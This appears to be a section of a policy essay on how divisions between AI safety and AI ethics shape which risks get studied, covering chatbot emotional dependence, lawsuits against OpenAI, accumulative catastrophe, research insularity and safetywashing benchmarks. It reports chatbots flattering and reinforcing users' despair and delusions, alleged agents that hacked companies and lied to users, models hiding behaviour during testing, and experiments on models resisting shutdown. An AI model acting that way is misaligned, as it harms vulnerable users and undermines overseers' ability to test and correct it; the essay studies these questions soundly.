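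However, governments can exclude a risk even when researchers have a test for it. Researchers had been measuring bias for years before 2025, with published methods and known error rates, but both governments set it aside. The evidence for bias was stronger than the evidence for most of the dangers that stayed on the American list, so political priorities explain its removal better than a lack of evidence does.

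The budget doesn't always follow either. CAISI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets. ABC News reports that it has no permanent leader, has stopped publishing its research and, according to two former officials, has begun reporting informally to a White House office. Some critics fear that the White House will soften its findings, while others think the connection could bring it more money. The government's framework for testing frontier models is voluntary. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported in September that the White House had finished the framework in August but had not released it, so outside researchers couldn't check or improve it.

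The same shortage could weaken the bills. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examined a proposal to require models to pass an assessment before release. It concluded that the rule would bind companies only as far as the centre had the staff and tools to keep up with every new model. The proposal relied on a new industry of private assessors, but the institute thought government assessors might be faster and more independent, since there were only about five frontier developers. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that in June the House science committee approved a separate bill by Obernolte that would write the centre into law and authorise its funding. Authorisation only permits the spending, so Congress would still have to appropriate the money each year.

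## What the divisions cost and what they protect

Official lists of AI risks include chemical weapons and hacking but rarely loneliness, so a company can address every listed risk without asking whether its chatbot isolates people. Critics blame such divisions for neglected harms, weak scrutiny and duplicated work. The evidence for these problems is uneven, and some of the divisions also protect good research.

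### Emotional dependence on chatbots

Researchers knew long before ChatGPT that people become attached to chatbots. Joseph Weizenbaum, who built the program ELIZA at MIT in the 1960s, worried about how readily people confided in it. By 2022 public-health researchers had described emotional dependence among users of Replika, a companion app.

The AI ethics and AI safety communities each studied part of how chatbots can harm vulnerable users. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh compiled lists of the risks that each field's papers discuss. Emotional over-reliance on AI is on the ethics list, and sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, is on the safety list. A case in which a chatbot encourages a suicidal teenager may involve both, because the chatbot goes along with the teenager's despair and the teenager trusts it. Large experiments on emotional reliance came late, and the trials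 cited in *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) date from 2025.

OpenAI once tracked persuasion as a risk category, which might have covered some of this. The category appeared alongside cybersecurity, weapons and model autonomy in the first version of the company's frontier safety framework, published in December 2023. Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) reported that recent models had already reached "medium" risk for persuasion when OpenAI dropped the category in April 2025.

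Under its revised *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI tracks a capability only if its risk meets five criteria. The table applies the criteria to emotional dependence and encouragement of self-harm. The verdicts are inferences from their wording, since OpenAI didn't publish such an assessment.

| Criterion | What OpenAI requires | Dependence and self-harm |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | A causal pathway from the capability to severe harm | Yes for individual deaths; uncertain for thousands |
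| Measurable | Tests that closely track the potential for harm | Partly; single replies are easier to test than months of conversation |
| Severe | Thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Not from one conversation; conceivable across all users |
| Net new | Not achievable at the same scale or cost with the tools of 2021 | Arguable; companion apps existed, but with far fewer users |
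| Instantaneous or irremediable | Harm that people feel at once, or that nobody can feasibly remedy | Death is irremediable; dependence grows slowly and may be treatable |

OpenAI said that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm and that many of the problems needed society-wide solutions. It also did not move persuasion to its "research categories", which are for risks not yet ready for tracking. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI said it would rely on its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. Most of these measures concern people who use ChatGPT to influence others, rather than ChatGPT's influence on its own users. The company also said it would keep studying emotional well-being, but outside the framework.

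Some people on the safety side objected. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, wrote that dropping persuasion was the big change he was "definitely not okay with", and that other companies' frameworks should have included it too. But the old category was about changing people's beliefs, so it might not have covered a chatbot that simply agreed with someone's despair.

In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had died by suicide in April, sued OpenAI. They alleged that ChatGPT had discussed suicide methods with him and discouraged him from turning to his family. OpenAI said it was working on emotional reliance, mental health emergencies and sycophancy. In October it added emotional reliance to its baseline safety tests, which had long covered suicide and self-harm. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) says the company consulted more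 than 170 mental health experts and reduced unsatisfactory responses by 65 to 80 percent. These are the company's own figures, and it used language models to grade the evaluations it published with them.

*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports dozens of private suits against OpenAI, as well as suits by Florida in June 2026 and British Columbia in September. On 14 October eight more states sued under their consumer protection laws. They allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be agreeable and engaging so that users would trust it, and that ChatGPT then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and helped people plan violence. The News International's *OpenAI sued by eight states over ChatGPT youth safety* (2026) also reports the allegation that ChatGPT fosters emotional dependence.

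The states also accuse OpenAI of creating rogue models that hacked into other companies and lied to users. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) quotes Idaho's complaint, which lists the loss of loved ones alongside "a plausible threat of civilizational collapse". The states could combine these harms because they argued that one company had misled the public about its safety testing. OpenAI replied that it had built protections for children and would keep improving them. No court has ruled on the claims.

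### Whether the boundary caused the gap

The boundary between fields explains only part of this case. OpenAI was already testing for suicide and self-harm, so the split between safety and ethics had not left the subject unexamined. Once the company decided to test for emotional reliance too, it had new tests and an updated model within about two months of launching GPT-5, so the expertise was available.

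The states offer a commercial explanation. They say that an agreeable chatbot keeps its users and that OpenAI put profit ahead of those users' safety. If they are right, a combined field would have produced more warnings, but the product might have been the same. Internal documents would be the best evidence of why OpenAI made its decisions, and a trial may make some of them public.

The usual tests were also poorly suited to detecting this harm. Dependence develops over many conversations, but 68 percent of the safety benchmarks reviewed in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) used isolated, single-turn interactions. A model could answer every question in such a test well and still harm someone who talked to it every night.

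The boundary probably mattered most for enforcement. OpenAI's framework can delay a release, but in 2025 the company removed persuasion from the risks it covers. The loss was limited, because a "medium" rating for persuasion had not stopped the release of earlier models. Commercial pressure and weak tests therefore seem more likely to be the main causes, though the narrow definition of severe harm removed a rule that might have helped.

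### Catastrophe by accumulation

Writers on existential risk have usually imagined a single overwhelming event. The philosopher Toby Ord wrote that a true existential catastrophe must be "the decisive moment of human history". In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) develops an accumulative alternative, in which smaller disruptions gradually weaken society's ability to recover until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse.

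She borrows the mechanism from systems analysis, which studies how connected parts affect one another:

1. Something goes wrong locally. An automated trading program makes an error, for example.
2. The effects spread to whatever depends on it, such as other trading programs.
3. Disruptions amplify one another. A government increases surveillance, citizens resist, and the government responds with still more surveillance.
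4. Past some threshold, a shock that society could once have absorbed causes a collapse.

Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040. Fake media have ruined public debate, automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and surveillance has destroyed trust in government. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts the power on three continents. Markets crash, people riot and disbelieve official information, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

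Most companies' safety frameworks would check for the cyberattack in this story but miss the years of damage that left society unable to recover from it. OpenAI, for instance, applies its five criteria to each risk separately, so it could reasonably conclude that manipulation, job losses and surveillance each fall short without considering their combined effects. Kasirzadeh calls this the "risk fragmentation problem".

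Kasirzadeh answers two possible objections. The first is that past civilisations collapsed without ending humanity. She replies that today's societies are much more closely connected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 disrupted the world. This example shows that shocks can spread worldwide, but it doesn't show that recovery would fail, since most economies recovered from the pandemic. The second objection is that the process is too complicated to predict. Kasirzadeh thinks this is a reason to monitor it, and proposes that bodies overseeing different sectors share data, as financial regulators do when they watch for risks to the whole banking system. Central oversight of the most advanced models would continue alongside the work of these bodies.

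Kasirzadeh's argument shows that the process is possible but not how likely it is. She does not say where the thresholds lie, and she leaves computer simulations to later work. The division between fields has not completely hidden the possibility. She notes that a growing number of scholars who study existential risk no longer assume a single decisive event, and safety researchers have written their own forecasts of a gradual loss of human control. The gap is wider in companies' rules than in the academic literature.

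### Insularity and outside scrutiny

An article in Transformer argues that AI safety researchers escaped the slowness of universities but gave up some of the checks universities provide. Many share funders, offices and friends with the people whose work they assess. A founder and several researchers at METR, for example, came from leading AI companies. The article found that people generally handled such conflicts in good faith, though the appearance of a conflict remains. Transformer's own main funder, Coefficient Giving, also funds much of the field.

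Some of the weak scrutiny comes from companies rather than the community's habits. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff closely reviewed papers before publication. The former employee said most comments from outside the research team were about how a paper would look, and that researchers avoided projects they didn't expect to get approved. This is one anonymous account, but it describes a filter that would remain even if every safety researcher submitted to ordinary conferences.

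Insularity also saves time. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, said that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which is "like three years in the rest of the world". An independent researcher who was hiring for a new team said it was much easier to hire someone he already knew than to vet a stranger. Peer review in machine learning would not always supply the missing scrutiny either, because overworked reviewers increasingly use ChatGPT to do their reviews, a practice the organisers of ICML have publicly condemned.

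*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, by Keivan Navaie of Lancaster University, argues that safety claims need stronger evidence than most machine learning results. A researcher who says a model can translate French only has to show it doing so, but one who says it will never help with a bioweapon has to rule out behaviour that may appear once in a million conversations and that the model might hide during testing. Navaie proposes eight principles, including independent verification. He also proposes four levels of disclosure so that researchers can have dangerous or confidential results checked without publishing everything.

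Navaie coded ten alignment papers to see how far current work falls short. Nine discussed their limitations substantively, and four reported worst-case or adversarial results. None cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim. The 95 percent confidence interval for the share of papers citing any such check runs from 0 to 27.8 percent.

Navaie concludes that independent verification can't be common in the field. The pilot is only tentative evidence for that, because he was the only coder and the sample was tiny. It is weaker evidence that safety research is unusually insular. Other scientists normally replicate a result after its publication, so a new paper in almost any field would count as unverified. Comparing safety papers with ethics papers and ordinary machine learning papers, and counting checks published later, would be more informative.

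### Research with people

Researchers in both fields aim to prevent harm to people but rarely study people. Bo and colleagues asked 93 researchers why, and interviewed 17 of them. They recruited mainly from attendees of the 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI). The largest groups were technical researchers (32), sociotechnical researchers, who study AI together with its users and institutions (26), and governance researchers (25).

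All groups valued research with people more than they practised it. Respondents especially wanted field studies, which observe people in ordinary settings. Bo and colleagues also asked how useful different methods would be for studying four risks, including loss of skills and human extinction. Technical researchers favoured human studies less strongly than sociotechnical researchers did, and all groups favoured them less when a harm was distant or minor.

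The respondents rated how much obstacles had affected them, from 0 (not at all) to 4 (highly). Lack of time averaged 2.6 and lack of funding 2.3. Doubts about whether the research would be useful or robust averaged 1.2, and worries about publication 1.0. After losing a grant, one interviewee gave up a planned study of how people's brains respond when they work with AI, which would have cost an estimated $300,000. Another estimated that a computational paper costs less than $1,000.

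These answers suggest that expense keeps more people away from human studies than disapproval does. The interviews contain clearer cases of boundary work. One doctoral student had an adviser who cared only about benchmarks and building human-level AI, so the student disguised a social interest as ordinary AI research. A woman in a theoretical group avoided human studies because she expected colleagues to dismiss them as "'woman' research". The survey can't show how common such experiences are, and people hostile to human studies were probably less likely to answer it.

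Without these studies, engineers can build the wrong remedy. Researchers in explainable AI spent years making systems give reasons for their outputs, assuming this would help users make better decisions. Experiments later showed that explanations could make people trust a system too much. Bo and colleagues fear that safety researchers will repeat this mistake on a larger scale.

### Repeated invention

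According to Transformer, researchers in natural language processing (the older field that studies how computers handle text) complain that newcomers to interpretability tend to "reinvent" or "rediscover" existing methods because they don't engage with academic venues. The article doesn't list the methods, so it is hard to judge how much time this wastes.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that safety and ethics papers share many subjects, including interpretability, data transparency and misleading benchmarks. Both fields use autoencoders, networks that learn to compress data and reconstruct it. Ethics researchers look for bias in what these networks learn, while safety researchers use them to find concepts inside a model. Shared tools don't prove that one field reinvented the other's work, because both could have taken them from general machine learning.

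Their best example of duplicated work is criticism of tests. Ethics researchers complained that many benchmarks lack a definition of what they measure. Safety researchers found that a probe meant to detect whether a statement is true might instead detect whether it contains a negation. In both cases, the test may not measure what its name suggests. This duplication has some value, because outsiders have more reason to believe a criticism that two groups reached separately. Nobody has measured how often the fields repeat each other's work or how much is lost when they do.

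### What separate fields do well

Specialists can tell good work from bad in their own subject. Bo and colleagues interviewed a governance researcher who described existing trials of how people work with AI as "really methodologically poorly designed and not controlled". If conferences began to require human participants, technical researchers might add a hurried survey to satisfy reviewers, which Bo and colleagues call "human-washing". Stricter standards from people trained in psychology or anthropology would benefit readers by keeping some papers out.

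Separate fields also develop methods in depth. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found few papers that engage seriously with both fields or place their concerns side by side. Of these, 42 to 50 percent discuss discrimination and toxicity as risks, compared with 35 percent of other papers. But only 18 to 25 percent use or propose methods to make systems fairer, compared with 30 percent of the others. These differences may be due to chance, but they fit the idea that people who write across the boundary mostly discuss problems, while specialists build the tools.

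Separating AI safety from AI ethics can give a field some protection from politics. When Britain dropped bias from its AI institute's work, research on loss of control continued, which might have been harder if ministers had seen the two as one subject. The separation protected safety research at that moment, but not ethics research. Separate names do not always help, since American officials removed both fields' terms from their research agreement.

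### Safetywashing

A boundary can also guard against safetywashing, the relabelling of general progress as safety work. Ren and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, looked for it in benchmarks. They combined many models' results on general ability tests into a single capabilities score, then checked whether models with higher scores also did better on safety benchmarks. If they do, a company can raise its safety score just by building a larger model.

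Around half of the safety benchmarks followed general ability closely. The table gives the pattern by subject.

| Relation to general ability | Subjects |
|---|---|
| More capable models score better | Alignment, scalable oversight, truthfulness, resistance to fixed attacks |
| Weak relation | Bias, resistance to attacks that adapt, calibration (whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy) |
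| More capable models score worse | Sycophancy, weaponisation risk |

A benchmark strongly related to general capability can still be useful, because a more capable model may really be more truthful, but its score is poor evidence for a separate safety effort. By this standard, dedicated research on bias is better justified than research on much of what safety researchers call alignment, so the test doesn't support excluding bias from safety. The sycophancy result also suggests that greater general ability alone would not have solved the problem in the chatbot case.

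Ren and colleagues then drew their own boundary, concluding that alignment theory is "a counterproductive paradigm" for guiding safety research and that empirical measurement should replace it. Their correlations show that some benchmarks are misleading, but can't show that a whole kind of theoretical work is useless, particularly since much of it never produces a benchmark.

Later work has cast doubt on measurement itself. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compared 56 benchmarks by how they rank models. Benchmarks meant to test the same ability generally ranked models similarly, but those with the same safety label often did not. Correlations between tests of refusal, safety detection and bias were frequently near zero or negative, so a model could look safe on one test of bias and unsafe on another. The study cautions that this does not necessarily mean the tests are bad, because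 one label may cover several separate problems.

*Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) cites similarly low agreement among four tests of AI agents (systems that act on a user's behalf). *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* found that only 38 percent of the benchmarks it reviewed based their definitions or measures on an established framework, regulation or social standard. So a benchmark that passes the test for safetywashing because it is unrelated to general ability can still fail to measure safety. A funder would need evidence that a benchmark is unrelated to general ability and that it measures safety before using its scores to decide what belongs in the field.

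### Joint conferences and shared problems

IASEAI tries to bring both communities to one meeting. The experts whom Bo and colleagues interviewed liked the idea, but two had reservations about the 2026 conference. One thought it still leaned towards AI safety because "the safety groups have money and presence". The other said the attempts to bridge the communities "didn't quite work this year". Two opinions are weak evidence, and a fairer measure would be whether attendees from different fields start projects together afterwards. That would take several years to find out.

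Shared problems give people a more definite reason to cooperate, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh propose several. One is how safeguards interfere with each other. A mathematical result in their sample shows that making a system both private and resistant to attack is harder than doing either alone, so a team that works on only one may damage the other. Another is whether AI systems that are safe individually remain safe when many of them interact. Among the papers that deal with both fields, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found only six on this theme.

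Joint teams can reproduce the division internally. In *The Shape of AI Ethics in Practice*, Jensen and Murthy studied six interdisciplinary AI teams through 30 interviews and the teams' proposals and reports. One team member explained that engineers solve problems "but the social science team takes care of people". The teams dealt with physical safety more readily than with data ownership or police surveillance, because safety was immediate and measurable. Another member said interdisciplinary projects took more time and brought no reward. Jensen and Murthy recommend designing projects so that each discipline depends on the other's results, and changing how universities reward slow work.

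### Cheap tests of disputed claims

Another remedy, tried in nanotechnology, is to fund a small test of a disputed claim before ruling the subject out. Britain did this for mechanosynthesis with a $3.1 million grant to Philip Moriarty. In AI, Hoes and Gilardi similarly used survey experiments to test one part of the distraction argument, which narrowed a dispute that had consisted mostly of assertions.

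This approach would have suited research on emotional dependence on chatbots. The money Britain gave Moriarty could have paid for about ten human studies at $300,000 each. Researchers could have assigned volunteers to more or less agreeable versions of a chatbot and followed their moods and friendships for several weeks. These studies could have shown whether the design that companies preferred made people more dependent, but not whether chatbots contribute to suicide, which is too rare to measure in a small trial.

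The approach works less well for catastrophic risk. Safety researchers can cheaply test whether a model resists shutdown in a simulated office, but sceptics and supporters disagree about what the result implies for a more powerful system. A funder could reduce this problem by having both sides write down, before the experiment, which results would change their minds and by how much. If neither side can name such a result, the funder would do better to spend the money on a different experiment.
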